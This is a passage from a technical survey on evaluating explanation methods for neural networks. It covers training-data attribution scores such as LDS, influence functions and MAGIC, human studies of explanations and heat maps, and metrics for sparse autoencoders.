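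Like retraining after removing input features, leave-one-out retraining misses the importance of duplicates. If the training set has two copies of a picture, removing either one alone has almost no effect, even if the network needs one of them.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which removes many examples at once:

1. Draw *m* random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, such as half.
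2. Train a network on each subset *S* and record its output *f*(*S*) for one test image.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attributions τᵢ of the examples in the subset: *g*(*S*) = sum of τᵢ over the examples in *S*.
4. Take the rank correlation between the outputs and the predictions, and average it over many test images.

If there are no ties and *d*ⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of subset *j*, then:

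LDS = 1 − 6 × (*d*₁² + … + *d*ₘ²) / [*m*(*m*² − 1)]

Suppose there are four training examples, A, B, C and D, with attributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The tester trains networks on four subsets:

| Subset | Predicted by adding attributions | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.7 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| B, D | 0.1 | 3 | 1.3 | 3 |
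| C, D | −0.1 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect prediction of the order scores 1, and random attributions score about 0.

The LDS depends only on the order, so multiplying every attribution by ten would not change it. As *GRASP* (2026) notes, a method can have a high LDS even if it gets the size of the effects wrong.

Retraining on random halves of the training set handles duplicates better than leave-one-out retraining. About a quarter of the subsets contain neither copy of a duplicated picture, so a method that gives both copies a score of zero will mispredict the outputs for those subsets. But a sum of scores can't describe how examples interact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different relationships between subsets and outputs can have identical attributions. For example,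 two examples can each get a score of one half when either one is enough, when both are necessary, or when each contributes half independently. The LDS can't show whether a method distinguishes these cases.

### The first results

Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of each dataset and trained five networks on each half, or 500 networks per dataset. They averaged the five outputs for each half and scored the methods on 2,000 test examples. The halves don't depend on the attributions, so the same 500 networks can test any number of methods, whereas ROAR needs new networks for every method.

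TRAK approximates the network as a linear function of its weights, compresses each training example's gradient and averages the results over several networks. TracIn compares the gradients of training and test examples at several points during training. Datamodels fit the attributions directly to the outputs of thousands of networks trained on random subsets. The table gives each method's LDS and, in brackets, the number of networks used to compute its attributions. In the QNLI task, a language model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

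| Dataset | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.145 (30,000) |

Datamodels can score higher than TRAK when they use even more networks. Influence functions scored low partly because Park and colleagues used gradients from the last layer only. With more layers, the calculation failed or ran out of memory.

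### How random variation limits the score

Two networks trained on the same data can give different outputs because they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. No attribution can predict this variation from the data, so even perfect attributions would score below 1. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) give the size of the effect in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*:

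Measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)

*R* is the number of networks trained on each subset. The ratio λ is the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. The formula holds for ordinary correlation, and rank correlation differed from it by at most about 0.02 in their tests. From their typical values of λ, the highest possible scores are roughly:

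| Dataset and network | λ | Maximum, one run per subset | Maximum, five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The two language models vary less, probably because every run starts from the same pretrained model. On CIFAR-10, correcting TRAK's 0.271 for this noise would raise it to only about 0.35, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

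Averaging more runs per subset reduces the noise, but with a fixed number of networks it leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer networks. A separate correction for the bias caused by having few subsets made results from 32 subsets as accurate as those from 96.

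Randomness affects the attributions too. *f-INE* (2025) reports that one training example received a high influence score when it appeared early in training and a much lower score when it appeared later. Averaging across runs also hides some real effects. Suppose the probability of "dog" is always 0.5 with a certain example in the training set, but without it is 0.1 in half the runs and 0.9 in the others. The average is 0.5 either way. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that methods should predict the whole distribution of outputs.

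### Repeating the same training run

A tester can remove the random variation by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data. The test then measures how this particular network would have turned out without certain examples, instead of how a new network would turn out on average.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) designed *MAGIC* for this question. It works backwards through every step of training to calculate exactly how fast the output changes with the weight given to each training example. To test it, they removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

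These numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier LDS results. Removing 1% of the data is a much smaller change than removing half, and predictions based on a rate of change are most accurate for small changes. The earlier methods also predict average behaviour, so a test on a single run puts them at a disadvantage. Even so, a correlation of 0.97 shows that attributions can predict the results of retraining almost perfectly under these conditions.

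MAGIC requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures need adjusting first. An outside auditor who doesn't know the original data order and starting weights couldn't repeat the training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the backward calculation takes about as much compute as training. One calculation covers every possible subset of the training data, but only for one output.

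### Language models that are too large to retrain

Tests such as the LDS typically require retraining a network hundreds or thousands of times, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025). The LDS has become a standard measure, but the computation it requires still limits it to small models. Vary and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and only fine-tuned it, on 4,656 pieces of text, but they still trained it 8,000 times to build a reliable reference.

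A less demanding option is to teach a model invented facts, so that the tester knows which documents it learned them from. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on facts such as the output of a made-up function. If *N* documents teach a fact, the score is the share of them that appear among the method's *N* highest-ranked documents.

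With one document per fact, TRAK scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC, an efficient form of influence function, scored 0.70. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC fell to 0.45. TRAK also fell to nearly zero when the training data included documents that imitated the wording of the question but described a different function. BM25, a search method that matches words, did well throughout. It never uses the model, so it can't be a faithful explanation of it, and a high score on this benchmark is therefore not enough to show faithfulness.

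When 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, so a method that estimates leave-one-out effects could correctly give all 50 a low score.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the usual training loss, whose gradient almost vanishes for words the model predicts confidently. When the model gives a word a probability of 0.99, this gradient is a hundredth the size of the gradient of an alternative loss, the negative log-odds. In one test with 50 documents per fact, switching to that loss and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring words raised a simple gradient method's score from 0.01 to 1.00. The new loss also improved results by up to 4.9 times in a retraining test on another benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, so the benefit isn't limited to invented facts.

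Park and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX to show that a document can state a fact without being the reason a model knows it. BM25 was better than TRAK at finding the documents that stated each fact, scoring 0.77 to TRAK's 0.42. But when they retrained a 300-million-parameter model without TRAK's top documents, its accuracy on the facts fell by 34%, compared with 10% without BM25's and 12% without the documents that the benchmark listed as stating the facts. The model may have combined several facts or learned from sentence patterns. For example, a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it work out that a person from Korea is Korean.

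Another substitute is the tail-patch score, which measures how much the probability of the text to be explained changes after the finished model is trained a little further on the top-ranked examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checks this score against full retraining without 20, 50 or 100 examples. The method with the best tail-patch results also did best after retraining, but the check covered only four test samples.

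*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for judging attributions by how much they improve decisions about pretraining data. This measures something useful in practice, but, as the paper acknowledges, the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

### The question influence functions answer

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. They calculate how the best weights would shift if the example counted slightly less in training, and extend that shift to full removal. For an output *f* and a training example *i*:

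Score of example *i* = (gradient of *f*) · *H*⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on example *i*)

The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight, chosen to minimise half the average squared distance to the values 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best weight is their average, 3, and removing the 6 would lower it to 2. To estimate this change without retraining, the gradient for the 6, which is 3 − 6 = −3, is divided by the curvature, 1, and by the number of examples, 4. The result is a predicted fall of 0.75, to 2.25. This is close to the true value of 2 even with four examples, and the estimate improves with more.

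Deep networks have many different sets of weights that fit the data well, and retraining may lead to a different one. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divide the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start:** influence functions start from the existing weights, while retraining starts from the initial ones.
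- **Proximity:** a damping term, which makes the calculation stable, also keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- **Non-convergence:** developers often stop training early, so further training changes the network even if no example is removed.
- **Linearisation:** influence functions treat a curved response as a straight line.
- **Solver error:** software only approximates *H*⁻¹.

The first three parts were the largest in their neural networks. Bae and colleagues call them differences between questions, and only the last two errors. The question that influence functions approximate is how the existing network would change if it fitted one example less well while keeping its other predictions and its weights nearly the same. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights θ that minimises:

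average of *D*(new output, old output) − (1/*N*) × loss on the removed example + (δ/2) × ‖θ − θ_old‖²

*D* measures how far the network's output on a training example has moved, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ is the damping strength.

To compare the two questions, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on handwritten digits. These are the rank correlations between the changes in test loss that influence functions predicted and the changes found in three ways:

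| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the existing weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With so few deletions, the individual values are imprecise, but the contrast between the first and last columns is clear.

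### A cheaper test and its limits

Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as an alternative standard for testing influence functions. A tester starts from the existing network, adjusts it to minimise the expression above and compares the change in output with the predicted change. This avoids the variation caused by different starting weights. It is still an extrinsic test, because it trains an altered copy of the network. It can also take only modestly less computation per example than full retraining, since Bae and colleagues used half as many passes through the data as the original training.

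*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF as the target for large language models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares predictions about groups of examples with the PBRF instead of with retraining. Groups are a harder case. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples.

Influence functions agree with the PBRF partly because Bae and colleagues derived the PBRF from the assumptions behind them. A high correlation shows that the calculation is accurate, but not that it measures what the user needs to know. An engineer looking for mislabelled examples that affect the current network may need only the local effect. A company deciding whether to leave a set of books out of its next model needs to know the effect of full retraining.

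The two answers are not always far apart. Averaged over ten models, EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.464 on the fine-tuned GPT-2, well above the near-zero correlations for single deletions. Fine-tuning always starts from the same pretrained weights, which probably brings retraining closer to the local question. MAGIC's results show that a first-order estimate can predict full retraining if it follows the whole training run instead of relying on the curvature around the final weights.

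## Human judges of explanations

An explanation can identify the right pixels or training examples and still be useless to the person who reads it. To find out whether it is useful, researchers need people, and they use them in four main ways:

| What people do | What the tester computes | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the regions or words that an explanation should highlight | Overlap between the marks and the explanation | Agreement with human expectations |
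| Predict the network's output | Accuracy with and without explanations | How well people can anticipate the network (simulatability) |
| Rate explanations | Average rating | How convincing people find them |
| Make decisions with the network's help | Quality of decisions with and without explanations | Practical benefit |

Few researchers run studies of this kind. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 128 (0.7%) reported a human study. Some of the others probably make no claim about human understanding, so the share is likely higher among papers that do.

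### Agreement with human annotations

The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel of a heat map falls inside a box that an annotator drew around the object. The score is the share of images where it does. Another common score, intersection over union, keeps the pixels above some threshold and compares the resulting region with the box:

Intersection over union = (area in both the region and the box) / (area in at least one of them)

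If the box covers 400 pixels, the region covers 300, and they share 200, the score is 200/500 = 0.4. For text, one collection of film reviews has a tag for each word, from very negative to very positive, and testers compare attribution scores with the tags.

These scores measure plausibility, because the annotator marks what a person would use, not what the network uses. For the network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful heat map highlights the snow, so it misses the box around the dog and fails the pointing game. A method that always marked the dog, regardless of the network, would pass.

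Networks and people can also reach the same answer in different ways when there is no obvious flaw like the snow. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about short documents, and it got 65.7% of them right. They then deleted the questions, leaving only the documents and answer options. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and in 68.4% of the cases where that answer had been correct. An annotator would mark the question's words as essential, but a faithful explanation of this model might often give them little weight.

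The experiment shows that human marks are an unreliable standard for judging explanations. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the questions when they were present, because the model may have had two ways to reach the same answer, like the network with duplicate features in the section on retraining.

Ju and colleagues accept that agreement with annotations can reflect the network's reasoning, because most attribution methods never use the annotations. For images, however, even an edge detector or a centred blob will often match the annotated box without using the network.

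Annotators may not even mark what other people need. In *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024), Zhang and colleagues split pictures of scenes into 50 segments and had one group of people rank them by importance. This group put the main object first and neglected its surroundings. A second group saw the segments appear one by one, and needed fewer of them to recognise the scene when the order came from an explanation method than when it came from the first group.

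### Predicting what the network will do

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its output on a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the "forward" test, each participant went through four stages:

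1. Study 16 examples with the network's outputs but no explanations.
2. Predict the network's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The score is the change in accuracy between the second stage and the fourth. In the "counterfactual" test, participants saw an input, its output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this first without explanations and then with an explanation of the original output. In one case, a review complained about a film but mentioned a funny moment, and the network classified it as positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME gave "funny" and "moment" enough positive weight to suggest that the output would stay the same, and it did.

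When participants are asked to predict a network's output, their prior knowledge can make the test meaningless. If the network is 90% accurate, a participant who ignores the explanations and gives the true label will predict its output correctly 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the network was right on half of them, which means this strategy succeeds only 50% of the time.

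An explanation can also reveal the output that participants are asked to predict. LIME's explanations include a predicted probability, so a participant who saw one beside a test input could read off the output. The forward test therefore includes explanations only for the examples that people study beforehand. By contrast, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an experiment by Treviso and Martins in which people predicted the output from the explanation alone, and explanations based on erasure and attention appeared useful. A method could do well in that design by encoding the label in its explanations, as L2X did with the position of a single pixel.

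The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both networks. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the output. Prototype is a separate network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored training examples. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that changes the output, and Composite combines the other four.

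| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the 20 results are statistically significant: LIME on income records and Prototype on the counterfactual test. Both are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME, for example, runs from about 2 to 20 points. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that LIME or Prototype helps, or that the other methods are useless.

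Participants always worked without explanations first, so some of the gain in the forward test could come from studying the same examples twice. Some participants also found it hard to remember what they had learned when they had to make predictions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* deals with this by alternating between study and prediction.

### A larger test with heat maps

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided the order effect by giving each participant only one kind of explanation. The researchers recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and their three main experiments used 723 people who passed the screening. Each experiment had eight groups of about 30. Six groups each saw heat maps from a different method, and one saw no explanations. The last group saw maps of eye-catching regions produced without using the network, in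 case any kind of map made people pay more attention.

Participants studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images without explanations. They did this three times with different images, and could look back at the earlier examples. The score, called utility, is:

Utility = accuracy of people who studied with explanations / accuracy of people who studied without them

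For example, the group shown Grad-CAM explanations predicted the outputs of a husky-or-wolf classifier that relied on the background with an average accuracy of 82.5%. The group without explanations averaged 61.6%, so Grad-CAM's utility is 1.34. The second classifier separated two families of leaves that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third was an ordinary ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

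| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching regions (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ⊙ Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly with both the huskies and the leaves. Grad-CAM and occlusion helped significantly only with the huskies, and plain gradients and Integrated Gradients only with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. This experiment is better evidence than the earlier one that heat maps can teach people something, and the control rules out the possibility that any map would have had the same effect.

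Colin and colleagues then compared utility with a faithfulness score, 1 minus the deletion score. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and the least useful methods on the first two tasks were among the best by deletion. They warn that too much focus on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. The data are too limited to support that warning, because the comparison covers only six methods per task and deletion is a doubtful measure of faithfulness. They do show that a developer can't rely on a good deletion score to mean that people will benefit.

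Simplicity did not fully explain the results either. The maps that compressed into the smallest files were the most useful for the huskies, but the leaves showed no clear pattern. Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map marks the ears of both species, the participant still doesn't know whether their shape or their width matters. Methods were also less useful when the regions they marked looked similar for both classes, which supports this explanation. It is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

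Researchers can avoid some of this work by training an algorithm to do the participant's task. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compares such algorithms with people on three tasks, including the forward test by Hase and Bansal. The algorithms did better with explanations that helped people than with those that did not. Researchers could use this approach to screen out explanations that lack the necessary information, but an algorithm might also learn from patterns that no person would notice.

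### Ratings

Asking people what they think of an explanation is easier than testing what they learned from it. Hicks and colleagues asked for opinions in their survey of medical professionals, described in the first section. But people may not know what information they need or whether an explanation has provided it.

Along with the predictions, Hase and Bansal collected participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. On income records, the Composite explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved participants' accuracy by only 0.3 points. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 points on income records. Both ranges include zero but also allow a modest link, so the result doesn't prove that ratings are uninformative.

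Ratings and performance did agree in *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where people saw only the parts of an image that a method had marked and had to recognise what it showed. Grad-CAM's selections worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but badly for objects, while those of another method, XRAI, showed the opposite pattern. Ratings followed the same patterns. People can probably judge whether they recognise a lighthouse from a fragment more easily than whether they have understood a network.

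### Making decisions with the network's help

Feng and Boyd-Graber's trivia experiment tested explanations on people who had a reason to care about the result. In Quizbowl, a question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first. A player can interrupt at any point to answer, gaining ten points for a correct answer or losing five for a wrong one. The computer teammate could offer three kinds of help: a list of its ten best guesses with scores, extracts from the documents that supported its top guess, and highlights on the important words in the question. For each question, the software chose at random one of the eight possible combinations to show the player, including no help.

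Feng and Boyd-Graber excluded people who answered very few questions, which left 30 experts who answered 1,983 questions and 30 novices from Mechanical Turk who answered 600. They used a regression to separate the effect of each kind of help from the player's skill and the question's difficulty. Highlights improved the experts' accuracy most, while extracts improved the novices' most. Adding highlights to the extracts helped the experts further but not the novices. On one question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw the extracts answered correctly before the halfway point, while nobody without them did so before 72% of the question had appeared.

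With the computer's help, the novices interrupted about as early as the experts but were wrong more often, because they were worse at recognising its bad suggestions. The experts sometimes distrusted correct suggestions. Three of them rejected its guess of "Copernicus", possibly because the supporting extract contained a confusing "not".

However, the players without explanations also did not see the computer's guess. The extracts appeared under a heading that named the top guess, so part of their benefit may come from the suggested answer. The result for highlights is easier to interpret, since highlights alone did not name an answer. A control group that saw the computer's answer without an explanation would isolate the explanation's value.

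In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues examined whether explanations help people notice a network's errors. They recruited 950 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 for each of 19 studies. The main task was to classify bird species, which few non-experts can do, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks that produce their own explanations. BagNet makes a heat map by adding up evidence from small patches, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to patches from training photographs.

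In the "agreement" task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the "distinction" task, they saw explanations for four possible labels and chose the correct one. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also guessed which label the network had chosen. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on the first task and 25% on the others.

| Result on bird images | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
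|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction, network right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed the prediction, network wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Found the correct label, network right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Found the correct label, network wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Found the network's label, network right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
| Found the network's label, network wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

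Participants believed most of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes or has just been told. They designed the distinction task to reduce this bias by having participants compare explanations for several answers. The agreement task shows that the explanations did little to correct misplaced belief, but it can't show how much of that belief they caused, because no group saw predictions without explanations.

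The low accuracy when the network was wrong is not necessarily a flaw in Grad-CAM. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should make the network's label look well supported, and 53.6% of answers identified that label. People who knew only which label had the strongest support would choose the wrong bird. Faithful explanations can therefore leave users no better at finding the right answer, unless the evidence they show looks obviously irrelevant.

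Kim and colleagues also scored the Grad-CAM maps with the pointing game, a variant of it, and intersection over union. None of these scores had a meaningful relationship with the participants' answers, so a map that covers the bird does not necessarily help people judge the prediction. Participants' average rating of their own understanding of the method fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they learned how well they had done, and several said they had expected to do better.

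### Meta-analyses of human decisions

Experiments on other tasks have had more positive results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses a study in which people tried to detect deceptive text and finds that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. It also estimates that if explanations helped people use the information in the text itself, accuracy could rise by roughly 10% in that study and 15% in another on judging sentiment, compared with having only the AI's prediction.

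*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Effects were measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. People with AI help did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

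They suggest that researchers should therefore pay less attention to explanations. That goes too far, because the average combines many kinds of explanation and task, and the quiz and heat-map experiments both found that the most helpful explanation depends on the user or the problem. A non-significant average doesn't mean that no explanation helps.

Their second meta-analysis suggests the opposite. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53, and by more when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). They report no corresponding advantage over the better of the human and the AI working alone.

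The later result is an association, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The agents may also have made undetected mistakes, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Generative models can write their explanations as text, so the finding provides little evidence about heat maps. The strongest evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign people to see the same AI answers with or without an explanation.

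People helped by an AI can do better than people working alone but worse than the AI alone. The 2024 meta-analysis describes an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In an experiment with the same design on bird photographs, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A study that reports only human accuracy with and without help doesn't show whether the combination is better than the AI alone.

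### Sample size, interface and cost

Participants vary so much that small studies can detect only large effects. In HIVE, individual scores typically had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With 50 people per method, two methods have to differ by about 12 points before the difference is statistically significant. Many explanation methods probably differ by less than that.

The results also depend on how the interface presents the explanations. Kim and colleagues found in pilot tests that ProtoTree's explanations, which can involve up to ten decisions, overwhelmed people, so participants completed only the last two. Colin and colleagues object that the test should penalize a complicated explanation for its complexity. Both choices are defensible, but the first tests whether the basic idea helps, while the second tests whether the explanation helps in the form its developers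 produced. In the quiz, highlights appeared on the question and the extracts appeared below it, so their positions may account for part of the difference between them.

Mechanical Turk workers may be poor substitutes for the intended users. The 2026 meta-analysis found that crowdworkers gained less from AI help than other participants. A null result with crowdworkers therefore doesn't show that doctors or engineers would gain nothing. However, studies with doctors or engineers have to control for more prior knowledge.

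Paying participants is inexpensive. Colin and colleagues paid each person $1.40 for five to eight minutes and put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. Kim and colleagues spent $70 on a Grad-CAM study with 50 people at $12 an hour. At the same rate, a ProtoPNet study would cost about $136 because its explanations took twice as long to work through. These sums are small compared with the cost of computation for the 2,700 networks that Hooker and colleagues trained for ROAR. According to Kim and colleagues, the greater burden is the time and expertise needed to design the study and build its interface.

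### Whether people should have the final say

Human benefit is arguably the final test of an explanation, because explanations exist for people. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but it helps nobody. Feng and Boyd-Graber argue on similar grounds that researchers can't realistically evaluate explanations without the people who will use them.

Jacovi and Goldberg made the opposing argument that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful because they can't see inside the network. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) provide evidence for this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

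They then showed 80 people with university degrees a later sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which was a cause of it. Participants picked the cause 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, they were right only about 40% of the time. In one example about running distances, the cause was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, not the sentence that contained the distance.

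The test may be stricter than a reader needs, because deleting a remark can change what the model writes next without changing how it solves the problem. But it is good evidence that people can't tell from fluent reasoning text which parts influenced which. Paying the participants cost roughly £1,000 at the rates Levy and colleagues state.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection is decisive against using annotations or ratings to measure faithfulness, since both use human opinion as the standard of correctness. It is weaker against simulatability tests, in which participants use the explanation to predict the network's output instead of judging the explanation, and the tester compares their predictions with the actual output.

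Even so, an unfaithful explanation can produce correct predictions. In the example of the network that reads only *x*₁ and ignores its exact copy, *x*₂, a person who wrongly concludes from an explanation that *x*₂ decides the output will still predict every ordinary case correctly. A counterfactual test can expose the mistake only if it includes edits that change *x*₁ and leave *x*₂ alone. A faithful explanation can also fail to help, as may have happened with the foxes, so a poor result with people doesn't show that a method is unfaithful.

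If people benefit from unfaithful explanations, whether the unfaithfulness matters depends on how long the benefit lasts. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps look sensible only when the network is right. The maps help users only because their appearance happens to match whether the network is correct. If an update to the network broke that link, the maps would look as convincing as before and lead the same users to wrong decisions.

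## Testing explanations of a network's internal parts

Some explanations concern a network's internal parts instead of its input or training data. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity of one layer into components that are meant to represent separate concepts. A circuit is a set of parts said to carry out one behaviour. Testers can check some properties of both using only the trained network, but they usually use a language model to judge whether a component means anything to a reader.

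### What an autoencoder has to reproduce

A layer of a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and any one number tends to respond to several unrelated things. An autoencoder rewrites this list *x* as a longer list *h*, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *h*:

*h* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the basic version, training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² plus a penalty on the total activity in *h*. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 2,304 numbers in one layer of Gemma-2-2B as 73,728 components, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

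Three common scores are intrinsic:

- **Sparsity:** the average number of components active on a word. Fewer are easier to read.
- **Explained variance:** 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − mean of *x*‖²). A perfect reconstruction scores 1.
- **Loss recovered:** (*H*₀ − *H*\*) / (*H*₀ − *H*). *H* is the network's usual loss in predicting the next word, *H*\* is its loss with *x̂* in place of *x*, and *H*₀ is its loss with zeros in place of *x*.

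Suppose the usual loss is 3.0, and it rises to 3.4 when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activity and to 11.0 when zeros replace it. The loss recovered is (11.0 − 3.4)/(11.0 − 3.0) = 0.95. If the tester used the layer's average activity instead of zeros, and the loss rose only to 7.0, the same reconstruction would score (7.0 − 3.4)/(7.0 − 3.0) = 0.90. The score depends on the choice of baseline, as scores for heat maps do.

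Good values on all three scores don't guarantee useful components. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited components could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one component active at a time, by keeping a component for every possible state of the layer. A reader would learn nothing from such components.

Rewarding sparsity can also distort the components. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" component and a "mammal" component. An autoencoder can activate just the "pig" component on such texts by learning "mammal except pig" instead of "mammal". This improves sparsity, but anyone who labels the "mammal except pig" component "mammal" will be wrong about pigs.

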